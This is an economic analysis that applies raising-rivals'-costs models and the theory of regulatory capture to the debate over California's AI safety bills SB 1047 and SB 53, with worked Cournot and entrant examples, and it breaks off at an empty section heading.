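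Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1987, wrote the condition as

S_a / (D_p − S_p) > C_a / x

Here *a* is the strictness of the rule and *x* is the dominant firm's output before the rule. S_a is the change in the fringe's supply as the rule gets stricter, and D_p and S_p are the changes in market demand and fringe supply as the price rises. C_a is the change in the dominant firm's total cost. The left side is the increase in the price the firm can charge, and the right side is the increase in its average cost.

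The condition is easier to meet when the rule cuts the fringe's supply a lot, when it costs the dominant firm little, and when a higher price doesn't lead customers to buy much less or fringe firms to produce much more. If customers would stop buying as soon as the price rose, the dominant firm would gain nothing from hurting its rivals.

Salop and Scheffman also found that rivals don't always suffer. An equal cost increase for all firms can raise the whole industry's profits if barriers keep new firms out, demand is inelastic enough, and the cost of producing one more unit rises by more than the average cost does. Price tends to follow the cost of the last unit, so firms earn more on all the others. Salop and Scheffman described such cases as closer to collusion than to predation.

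The model assumes that the dominant firm can set the strictness of the rule, but in a legislature rivals can lobby too. It also mostly leaves out benefits outside the market, such as fewer accidents, so a firm's gain from a rule doesn't make the rule bad.

### Two equal firms

The model of a dominant firm with a fringe of small rivals poorly describes an industry in which a few large firms compete. A standard alternative is the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses its output given the others' output. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of P = 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output, and each unit costs either firm 10 to make.

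If the firms' unit costs are c₁ and c₂, firm 1 maximizes its profit by producing (100 − c₁ − q₂)/2, where q₂ is firm 2's output. Likewise, firm 2 produces (100 − c₂ − q₁)/2, where q₁ is firm 1's output. Solving the two equations together gives firm 1 an output of (100 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3. Its profit is the square of that output, because its margin on each unit equals the number of units it sells. With both costs at 10, each firm makes 30 units, the price is 40, and each earns a profit of 900.

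The table shows what happens when a rule adds to these unit costs.

| Added to firm 1's unit cost | Added to firm 2's unit cost | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.00 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 10 | 44.00 | 1,024 | 576 |
| 5 | 5 | 43.33 | 803 | 803 |
| 5 | 8 | 44.33 | 860 | 693 |
| 5 | 0 | 41.67 | 711 | 1,003 |

Firm 1 gains only in the second row, where its cost rises by 2 but the price rises by 4, and it sells two more units. When the rule costs both firms 5, the price rises by only 3.33 and the firms absorb the rest. When the rule raises only firm 1's cost, firm 2 takes some of its sales and earns more than it did without the rule.

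If the rule adds *a* to firm 1's unit cost and *b* to firm 2's, the formula for output implies that firm 1's output changes by (b − 2a)/3. Firm 1's profit rises only if its output rises, so it gains only if *b* is more than twice *a*.

Salop and Scheffman's test gives the same answer. If firm 1's output stays at 30 and firm 2's cost rises by 10, firm 2 cuts its output by half as much, from 30 units to 25, and the price rises from 40 to 45. That increase of 5 is more than the 2 that the rule adds to firm 1's cost, so firm 1 gains from the rule.

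In the fourth row, the rule costs firm 2 more than it costs firm 1. Firm 1's market share rises from 50 percent to almost 53 percent, but it still loses money. Finding that large firms gained market share after a new rule is therefore not enough to show that they were better off.

With more firms, firm 1 gains when its rivals' cost increases add up to more than its own increase multiplied by the number of firms. In an industry of five, if a rule burdens all four rivals equally, firm 1 gains when each rival's cost rises more than 1.25 times as much as its own. If the rule burdens only one of the four, that rival's cost must rise more than five times as much. A firm can therefore gain fairly easily from a rule that gives it an advantage over all its rivals, but much less easily from one that hurts a single competitor.

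These thresholds are specific to the Cournot model and change under other assumptions. If customers don't regard the products as close substitutes, firm 1 gains less from its rivals' higher costs, so the threshold is higher. If two firms with identical products and equal costs compete purely on price, they earn no profit to begin with, and firm 1 gains from any rule that costs firm 2 more than it costs firm 1. I would not put much weight on the exact number two, but in most models a modest advantage in compliance may be too small for a firm to gain from a costly rule.

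### A fixed cost and a small entrant

Many compliance costs are fixed, unlike the per-unit cost considered so far. A company has to write a safety protocol only once, whether its model has a thousand users or a hundred million. AI development already has high fixed costs for training and low costs for serving each additional user, as Vipra and Korinek (2023) describe in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends toward concentration, and they warn that incumbents might use "strategic lobbying" to keep new firms out.

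Unlike a unit cost, a fixed cost doesn't change how much a firm wants to produce. If a rule charged firm 1 a fixed 20 and firm 2 a fixed 200 in the example above, both would still make 30 units at a price of 40. Firm 1's profit would fall by 20 to 880 and firm 2's by 200 to 700, so firm 1 would gain nothing from its rival's larger loss. In this model a fixed cost helps a firm only if it drives a competitor out or stops one from entering.

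That is more likely to happen to a small, inefficient competitor. Suppose an incumbent has a unit cost of 10 and an entrant has a unit cost of 50. The incumbent makes about 43 units, the entrant makes about 3, and the price is about 53. The incumbent's profit is about 1,878 and the entrant's is about 11.

A new rule now imposes a fixed compliance cost of 20 on each firm it covers. If it covers both firms, the entrant would lose about 9 by staying, so it leaves. The incumbent becomes a monopolist, makes 45 units, sells them at 55 and earns 2,025. After paying the 20 it keeps 2,005, which is 127 more than before. If the rule exempts the entrant, the entrant stays, prices and output don't change, and the incumbent's profit falls by 20, from 1,878 to 1,858.

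| | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,878 | 11 |
| Rule binds both firms | 2,005 | Leaves the market |
| Rule exempts the entrant | 1,858 | 11 |

The incumbent gains only if the fixed cost is between about 11 and 147. Below that range, the entrant pays the cost and stays, so the incumbent only loses. Above it, the cost is more than a monopoly is worth to the incumbent. An entrant with a lower unit cost is also harder to drive out. If its unit cost were 40, it would earn 100, so a compliance cost of 20 wouldn't remove it.

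A weakness in the argument is that a compliance cost is most likely to remove the competitors that constrained the incumbent least. In the example, the entrant was holding the price down by less than 2. An incumbent might care more about what a small rival could become, but the model leaves that out because it covers a single period. It also leaves out investors. A start-up that expects large profits later can pay for compliance with money it has raised, even if it is losing money today.

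### Stigler, and Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists

People often use "raising rivals' costs" interchangeably with two broader ideas about regulation. One comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the University of Chicago economist George Stigler wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He listed what an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new firms, measures against substitute products or in favor of complementary ones, and help in fixing prices. He proposed that every industry with enough political power would seek to control entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

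Later writers identified Stigler's article with "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it. His theory is about why rules exist and whom they serve, while Salop and Scheffman's is about which firms gain from a given rule, regardless of who wrote it or why. An industry can collect a subsidy without raising anybody's costs, and a firm can gain from a rule that legislators wrote entirely for the public good.

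Stigler also gave a reason to expect exemptions for small firms. Politicians respond to votes and sympathy as well as to market share, so small firms have more influence over a regulation than over an unregulated market. When the federal government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. Large firms that ask for regulation may therefore get a version that favors their smaller competitors.

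While reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s, Bruce Yandle found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly ones, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), written when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, he compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists openly campaign for such laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because the laws shut down their legal competitors.

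Yandle's theory concerns the coalition behind a rule. It does not require the Baptists to be insincere or specify how much the bootleggers have to gain. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called it "perhaps novel but crude". The theory's usual weakness in practice is that one company can play both parts, so a company's support for a bill can't show which part it is playing.

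The bootleggers are unusual in that the closing law adds nothing to their own costs, because they already operate outside it. A rule that exempts small firms likewise adds nothing to those firms' costs.

The two worked examples suggest that a large firm would need Baptists to win a lobbying fight against another large firm, but not against a small entrant. In the two-firm case, a rule adds 2 to firm 1's cost and 10 to firm 2's, and as a result firm 1 gains 124 and firm 2 loses 324. Firm 2 would be willing to spend more to stop the rule than firm 1 would to pass it, so firm 1 should expect to lose unless others publicly support the rule. In the entrant case, the incumbent gains 127 and the entrant loses only 11, so the incumbent could out-lobby the entrant alone.

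### The entrant version and the peer version

The claim that large AI companies want regulation in order to hurt their competitors can mean two things, and the same evidence can count against one but not the other.

In the entrant version of the theory, incumbents favor costly rules because the rules burden smaller or future rivals more. This version depends mostly on fixed costs, which a company with more sales can bear more easily. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more generally that laws written for particular technologies tend to entrench incumbents. If the entrant version is right about a bill, established companies should support the bill as a group, and small companies should oppose it.

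An exemption for small firms reverses the prediction. The incumbent gained 127 when the rule applied to the entrant but loses 20 when the entrant is exempt, so the incumbent should oppose the rule, or at least try to remove the exemption. The exempt firm should be indifferent, or even in favor if the rule raises its larger rivals' unit costs. In the two-firm table, the firm not covered by the rule earned about 103 more than before.

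An exemption may not remove the effect completely, because a start-up that expects to outgrow it has to plan for the cost. But by the time the start-up loses the exemption, it will be larger and have more revenue to cover that cost. If the entrant in the example became as efficient as the incumbent, it would earn 900 and could easily afford 20. The entrant version is most plausible when the duties begin before the entrant has revenue.

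In the peer version, one large developer favors a rule because it burdens other large developers more than itself. Exempting small firms does little to weaken this explanation as long as the rule still covers the developer's main rivals. If the explanation is right, the large companies should split, with support coming from the one that already does most of what the rule requires. That company should also resist amendments that make compliance cheaper for its peers.

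The conditions for the peer version are harder to meet. As the fixed-cost example showed, a one-time expense doesn't help the supporter against a rival that can afford it. The rule has to add to the rival's costs for each additional user or sale, as liability for harm might, or stop the rival from selling something valuable. The supporter's resulting advantage over its peers also has to be large enough to cover its own costs under the rule.

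| | Entrant version | Peer version |
|---|---|---|
| Who should support the rule | Established companies in general | The large developer that can comply most cheaply |
| Who should oppose it | Small companies and potential entrants | Other large developers, especially those with the most to change |
| Effect of exempting small firms | Reverses the prediction: incumbents should oppose the rule | Small, if the large rivals remain covered |
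| Costs that make it work | Fixed costs high enough to remove or deter small rivals | Costs that grow with use, or limits on what a rival can sell |

### Evidence from other industries

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that every state placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks, so they had an interest in strict limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

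Stigler compared truck weight limits across 48 states and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroad hauls were longer, so that trucks competed with them less, and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence that the rules followed economic interests, but weaker evidence about any particular railroad's lobbying. The interests were also those of two different industries rather than rival firms in the same one.

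In *Predation through Regulation*, a 1985 working paper published as a journal article in 1987, Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas examined which manufacturers gained and lost from the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1974 to 1978. They measured the burden of OSHA's rules by the penalties it imposed and the burden of the EPA's rules by what industries spent on running pollution controls. They then estimated whether the effect on wages and profits varied with the size of an industry's plants, the share of its workers in unions, and the share of its employment in the Northeast and Midwest (the "Frostbelt").

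The rules lowered profits on average, but the effect was better for industries that were more unionized or more concentrated in the Frostbelt. With other factors at their averages, moving from the least to the most unionized industry raised the estimated return on assets by 12.8 percent, and moving from the least to the most Frostbelt-concentrated industry raised it by 8.7 percent. Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionized Frostbelt firms were gaining wealth at the expense of small, nonunion firms in the South and West.

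The result for size, which matters most to the entrant version, was much weaker. Larger plants were associated with better wages under regulation, but the advantage of size in the profit estimates was very weak at first. It became marginally significant only when Bartel and Thomas let it taper off, and it then disappeared at about 205 employees. With the other two factors at their averages, the estimated effect of regulation on profits was negative at every plant size they reported. They suspected that workers had captured most of the gains, or that their profit data were poor.

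The study is therefore better evidence that rules can transfer money between established firms with different characteristics than that size alone makes regulation profitable. Bartel and Thomas inferred these transfers from industry averages rather than observing them between individual firms. Their findings about who gained also don't show that the winners had asked for the rules. They called the effects "predatory" but acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether the rules' benefits to the public outweighed their costs.

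They also cite studies with more direct evidence on small firms. George Neumann and Jon Nelson found that enforcement of the 1969 coal mine safety law caused small mines to close, and Peter Pashigian found that larger plants could comply with environmental rules more cheaply per unit. Some environmental rules also set tighter standards for new plants than for old ones, which is the opposite of an exemption for newcomers. The entrant version of the theory fits such rules very well.

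The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law enforced since May 2018, offers a more recent test in the technology industry. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the study's measure of concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook increased their relative shares.

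Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators were watching most closely. Because the study compares vendor use before and after a known date, it is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of different industries. But it counted vendors on websites and did not measure profits. The largest vendors gained a bigger share of a smaller total, and a firm can gain share and still lose money, as the fourth row of the two-firm table shows. The GDPR also gave small companies only limited relief, so the result is a poor guide to a rule that exempts them.

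Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, has proposed a milder version of Stigler's theory that fits these findings fairly well. As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes it, rules that improve health or safety can still weaken competition. For example, large drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

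Large firms can benefit from such rules without having asked for them. ProMarket (2021), reassessing Stigler's article after 50 years, found that his theory has trouble explaining how regulation begins, because industries often oppose new rules. A firm may fight a rule, lose, and later find that the rule has hurt its smaller competitors more.

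## The view that the bills protected incumbents

Most people who said that SB 1047 would protect incumbents meant that its likely effect would be harder for start-ups and open-source developers to bear than for OpenAI or Google, whatever those two companies wanted. A few critics also made a claim about motive, that large AI companies were seeking such rules to hold off competitors. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Their opposition is compatible with the claim about effect, because a company can lose money under a rule that hurts its smaller competitors even more. The claim about motive would have to be revised to account for it.

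### The case that SB 1047 favored large companies

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the most detailed case for this view. It had more than $35 billion in committed capital and managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, so it had a direct interest in the prospects of new entrants. In July 2024, Wiener publicly accused the firm and the start-up incubator Y Combinator of making "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" about the bill (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, replied on August 2 (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

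Ramaswamy argued first that the $100 million threshold would not exempt start-ups for long. Several companies in the firm's portfolio had already raised well over that amount to pay for training. He cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, which is about tenfold every 20 months. He compared the bill's thresholds to 1990s export controls, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than today's smartphones. He also pointed out that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so a start-up that adapted someone else's large model might have the same duties as the company that built it.

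His second argument was that legal costs would weigh more heavily on start-ups. Large software companies have "armies of lawyers", he wrote, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel, and even well-funded ones spend most of their money on computing. He expected the requirement to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury to make this worse, because cautious lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable danger. He concluded that the bill would increase concentration in the AI market. This is the fixed-cost argument from the theory of raising rivals' costs, and it works only if the small firms have to pay these costs.

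Ramaswamy also argued that the bill favored closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, over open ones. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many start-ups, explained in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the developer of an open model can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. The alliance noted that nobody had yet released an open model at the 10^26 threshold, and it thought the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that start-ups feared that Meta might stop publishing its models to limit its liability, leaving companies that couldn't afford to train their own with nothing to build on. On this account, the bill would hurt start-ups that use Meta's models even if it never applied to them.

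Engine, a nonprofit that lobbies for start-ups, made a similar argument without disputing Wiener's claim that the bill would cover only a handful of developers at first. Engine (2024) warned of "regulatory moats". It argued that if the bill discouraged companies from developing models, start-ups would have fewer suppliers competing on price and quality. It also doubted that regulators would keep the thresholds where they were. Engine liked the CalCompute plan but wanted the state to pursue it in separate legislation.

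Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded Google Brain and the education company DeepLearning.AI, focused more on who would control the rules after the bill passed. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he called the five-member board that would oversee the planned Frontier Model Division "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture". The division could charge developers fees and change the computing threshold at which a fine-tuned model came under its oversight. Ng thought companies hostile to open source would lobby it for costlier requirements, and that volunteer developers with no revenue couldn't afford the lobbyists, auditors or lawyers to resist. His argument assumes that large companies would use the law once it passed, whether or not they had wanted it.

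Ng made the claim about motive in an essay for TIME after the Assembly passed the amended bill. He wrote that some providers of proprietary models had "lobbied intensely for regulations to kneecap" open-source competitors, but he did not name them. Google and OpenAI, the most prominent sellers of proprietary models, had both opposed this bill.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who later helped lead Newsom's working group, worried about universities as well as small companies. She told Bloomberg Law in June that the bill "might protect the Big Tech". The institute she co-directed received some funding from Google and IBM. Li (2024) argued in Fortune in August that no developer could predict every use of its model, and that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might delete. Academic models were too small for the bill to cover, but she pointed out that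 this could change if governments invested more in public research.

Y Combinator's letter was mostly about liability. More than 130 start-up founders signed it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The letter said that people who abuse a model should be responsible for its misuse, and that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

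Two facts in these sources count against the idea that large companies were behind SB 1047. Bloomberg Law reported that groups representing the industry's largest players had opposed the bill since February and start-ups became vocal only around May. Ramaswamy himself wrote that the bill had drawn concerns from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem".

### The complaints and the final bill

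Most of these critics wrote before Wiener's August 15 amendments, which dealt with several of their complaints. The table compares their main complaints with the bill the Legislature passed.

| Complaint in mid-2024 | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning could make a start-up a regulated developer at any cost (Andreessen Horowitz) | Fixed. Fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million, and no agency could lower that figure |
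| Anyone who modified a covered model would fall under the law (Andreessen Horowitz) | Fixed or mistaken. The developer duties applied only to those who trained a covered model or did that much fine-tuning |
| Developers could go to jail for misjudging risks (Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Ng) | Fixed. The perjury clause was gone |
| The shutdown requirement would reach downloaded copies (AI Alliance, Li) | Fixed. It covered only models and derivatives the developer controlled |
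| Rivals could obtain confidential safety documents through public-records requests (Andreessen Horowitz) | Fixed. Safety protocols and audit reports were exempt, and published copies could omit trade secrets |
| Developers would have to certify a model's safety before they could test it (Engine) | Mostly fixed. A testing plan came before training, but the assessment of the model itself came before release |
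| Lobbyists could capture the regulator (Ng) | Partly fixed. The division and its fees were gone, but a state agency could still change the computing thresholds and write audit rules |
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse (Li, Y Combinator) | Partly fixed. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, but the duty of care still extended to some copies outside the developer's control |

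Some critics may have misread the bill even before August. Ramaswamy thought the shutdown requirement applied to every covered model, including those no longer in the developer's control. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, a public reply to Li, Marcus read the version current at the time as exempting open models once they left the original developer's control. The final wording settled the question in Marcus's favor.

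Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, presented the $10 million floor as a protection for open-source developers. Ng agreed that the dollar thresholds and the removal of the perjury clause had made the bill "less bad", but he still thought it would raise the cost of open-source work and discourage companies from releasing open models.

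The final bill also weakens Ng's prediction of capture. It reserved one of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. But it barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated, so Google or OpenAI could not have placed an employee there. The large companies could still have lobbied the agency that wrote the rules, which is the usual route to capture.

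Li's concern for the public sector was probably misplaced. The final bill defined a "developer" as a kind of "person", a term that covered individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations. A public university such as Berkeley would therefore probably not have been a developer, however large its models, though a private one such as Stanford could have been.

The argument about thresholds has weaknesses unrelated to the amendments. Ramaswamy counted at least three existing models above 3×10^25 operations, but he was counting the computing used in initial training, and the bill applied that figure to the fine-tuning of models it already covered. More importantly, the bill covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded thresholds for both computing and cost. Cheaper computing makes it easier to reach the computing threshold but harder to reach the cost threshold.

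Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, and the price of an operation halves every two years. A start-up whose largest run uses 10^25 operations spends $10 million on it. If its runs grow 4.1-fold a year, it reaches 10^26 operations in about 20 months, but that run costs only about $57 million, which is below the bill's $100 million threshold. At the same growth rate, its runs pass $100 million about half a year later. So the bill would have covered more start-ups over time only if they spent more than $100 million on a single run, and a company that spends that much is not small in the usual sense.

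The comparison with smartphones fits SB 53 better because that law sets no minimum training cost. As prices fall, a training run costing a few million dollars could eventually bring a company under the law. The company would owe only the lighter duties unless it also had more than $500 million in revenue.

Two arguments against SB 1047 still hold. The first is that the bill covered companies based on their spending, regardless of their income. A newcomer that raised enough money for one very large run would have owed the same safety protocol, audits and reports as Google, possibly before it had any customers. The claim that the bill protected incumbents from new entrants is most plausible here. But very few companies would be in this position, and investors willing to pay $100 million for computing would probably also pay the legal costs of complying.

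The other is the treatment of open weights. Besides its duty of care to prevent critical harm, a developer had to take reasonable care that a derivative's actions could be traced back to that derivative, which is difficult when strangers run copies on their own machines. The bill voided contract terms that shifted liability to users in exchange for access to the model, so an open license could not have transferred the risk to people who downloaded the model. Read literally, the definition of a derivative excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, the most likely kind of change to an open model. But the developer still had to plan tests for the risks of such changes.

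These duties would have burdened Meta more than companies that sell access to closed models, which fits the peer version of the thesis. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes a critic who called the bill "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps with closed models". Anthropic, which sells a closed model, leaned toward the bill. But Google and OpenAI opposed the bill even though they would have gained the same advantage over Meta, so the advantage was either too small to matter to them or smaller than their own costs.

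### The charge against Anthropic over SB 53

Much of the complaint about start-ups doesn't apply to SB 53, because a newcomer with plenty of investment but little revenue escapes the heavier duties. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as an attempt to cover the largest developers while sparing smaller companies. The remaining accusation is about Anthropic, the only large developer that endorsed the bill before it passed. The accusation, which follows the peer version of the thesis, is that Anthropic already did what the law would require, so its competitors might have more to change.

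An earlier remark by Amodei makes the accusation more plausible. In a June 2024 podcast interview reported by Goldman, he said that SB 1047 was premature and that the industry should first reach a consensus around a "responsible scaling policy", the name of Anthropic's own safety protocol. If the industry had copied that protocol and the state had then written it into law, Anthropic would have had a large say in what its competitors had to do. But Amodei may have sincerely believed that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, which is the reason Anthropic gave lawmakers the following month.

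But SB 53 gives Anthropic little of this advantage. The law holds each large developer to a framework it writes itself, so OpenAI doesn't have to adopt Anthropic's. Anthropic has said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar practices. The extra cost would fall mainly on a large developer that had published little. Most of it would be the fixed cost of writing and reviewing documents, which gives Anthropic no advantage over a competitor that can afford it.

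A better version of the accusation is that Anthropic, if it meant to keep its own safety program whatever happened, would gain from a law that stopped competitors from saving money by dropping theirs. Anthropic had warned of that danger in its endorsement. This version differs a little from raising rivals' costs, since the law would only keep those costs from falling, but the commercial effect is the same. The gain is probably small here too. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so cutting back would be more embarrassing than expensive.

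On October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks responded on X to a post by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder. Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. This is the entrant version of the thesis, in which start-ups are the victims.

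Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", and compared the law's disclosures to the labels on food and medicine. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

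A week after Sacks's post, Amodei answered at more length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to the exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and wrote that Anthropic had supported it to protect start-ups and had "proposed an early version of it". He added that damaging start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

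The exemption is a good answer to Sacks, though Amodei overstated it. He wrote that SB 53 applied only to the very largest companies, but smaller frontier developers also have duties under it, though lighter ones. The final threshold was not necessarily Anthropic's proposal, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted the increase among the concessions to opponents. But Anthropic was clearly above the threshold, so the bill burdened it as well as its rivals. Amodei put its annualized revenue at $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier.

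His point about customers is weaker, because it covers start-ups that build products on Claude but not those that train their own large models, which are competitors. An exemption that Anthropic favored would help those competitors too, which is better evidence. Amodei had earlier told KQED that Anthropic didn't want "to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition" (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). A skeptic could conclude that the company wanted the exemption for its reputation, but the start-ups would escape the heavier duties whatever its motive.

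Sacks has a stronger argument if by "frenzy" he means state regulation as a whole. Anthropic had opposed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Following different rules in many states is harder for a start-up than for a large company, as Engine had warned Wiener in 2024, so Anthropic might gain from a patchwork of state laws even if each law were mild. But Amodei wrote that the company preferred a uniform federal standard. Senators also rejected the moratorium 99–1, so it is hard to hold one company principally responsible for the result.

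### Rules that incumbents can shape

Most large AI companies opposed SB 1047, but they could still want regulation for their own benefit if they favor costly rules only when they expect to shape them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the federal government should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. Goldman recalled that many people suspected Altman's motives when he asked Congress for regulation.

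A license would suit an incumbent better than either California bill because it controls entry, and Stigler thought every politically powerful industry would seek that control. Altman's capability threshold would spare most small companies, but a serious challenger would need permission just as it became a threat, and any delay would help the companies already selling powerful models. A new federal agency would also need technical advice, which it would probably get from those same companies. By contrast, SB 1047 and SB 53 let a newcomer train a model without asking for approval. SB 1047 also exposed established developers to lawsuits in which they could be compared with one another.

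This revision is reasonable, but it gives up the original claim. If the companies opposed SB 1047 because it wasn't the kind of rule that protects them, then those who called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by large companies were wrong. The revised argument is about federal licensing, and California's record provides only an indirect test of it.

The thesis also risks becoming impossible to disprove. A believer can explain a company's support for a rule by saying that the company expected to shape it, and its opposition by saying that it did not. The only evidence of influence is then the company's own position, which the thesis is supposed to explain. To avoid this, one has to judge from a rule's text and history whether incumbents could shape it, before looking at who supported it.

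By that standard, the June 2024 version of SB 1047 should have had some appeal. Its Frontier Model Division could have issued guidance and changed thresholds for years, and Ng expected companies to capture it. Yet no large developer publicly defended the division, and Anthropic asked Wiener to abolish it. Wiener was also willing to negotiate, and told Goldman he had accepted some of the amendments people in the industry suggested. OpenAI still rejected the August bill without naming a clause whose removal would have changed its mind. These facts count only moderately against the repaired thesis, because the companies may have expected less influence in Sacramento than in Washington.

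SB 53 is less useful as a test because it costs small competitors very little, so the revised thesis gives incumbents no reason to want it. Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse the bill, even though it is easier for companies to shape than most rules, since each large developer writes its own framework. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Trade associations complained that SB 53 was too easy on small developers, which fits the thesis better, but they also opposed the bill.

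A federal licensing bill with a real chance of passing would be a much better test. If the thesis is right, the established developers should spend money and political effort supporting the bill, and they should resist exemptions and fast approvals for newcomers. The thesis would be wrong if they opposed the bill or did nothing to help it, even though they could easily comply and had a large part in writing the standards. OpenAI's letter of August 2024 is early evidence against the thesis, because Kwon did not include a license in his list of federal measures that OpenAI supported.

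## The view that the opponents were avoiding costs of their own

The simplest explanation for Google, Meta and OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is that they would have had to obey it. The bill's main duties applied to companies that spent more than $100 million training a single model, and these three were among the few likely to do so. If the bill would have cost them more than they could gain from its effect on competitors, they had a business reason to oppose it, whatever they said about start-ups.

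After the veto, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported SB 1047, answered the charge of regulatory capture. He wrote that many critics had called the bill a Trojan horse for the big AI companies, but that three of the biggest had come out against it and proved the critics "exactly wrong". That is a good argument about what the three companies wanted, but not about how the bill would have affected start-ups.

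The journalist Garrison Lovely put more weight on the companies' earlier statements. Their leaders had warned that AI might cause human extinction and had said they wanted regulation, but Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, found that none of the major developers supported SB 1047. He concluded that the industry was "defending their perceived material interests" against civil society groups, workers and the public. A company can perceive an interest in fighting a bill because it has overestimated the bill's costs.

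Wiener put this view more mildly. In response to Meta's June 2024 letter, he said he was grateful for feedback but that some in the technology sector opposed every form of AI regulation, "no matter how limited or narrow", the Washington Examiner reported. He also told legislators that companies might resist a rule that matched their own promises because nobody knew who would run them in five years or what profit pressures they would face by then.

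This view is hard to reconcile with the supporters' defense of SB 1047. They said the bill mostly required what the developers already claimed to do, and the major laboratories had signed voluntary testing commitments with the White House and at international meetings. If complying would have cost the developers almost nothing, they had little reason to use money and political favors to fight the bill.

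SB 1047 would have brought in outside auditors and protected employees who exposed broken promises. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024) that companies opposed it so that safety would stay optional. A company that tests its models voluntarily can cut the tests short when a competitor is about to release something better. Under SB 1047, it could have ended up in court for doing so. Part of the bill's cost was therefore the loss of that choice, which may be very valuable to a company in a race even if it never expects to use it. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* describes the same pressure, arguing that without regulation, a company that takes precautions puts itself at a competitive disadvantage.

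### Liability and penalties

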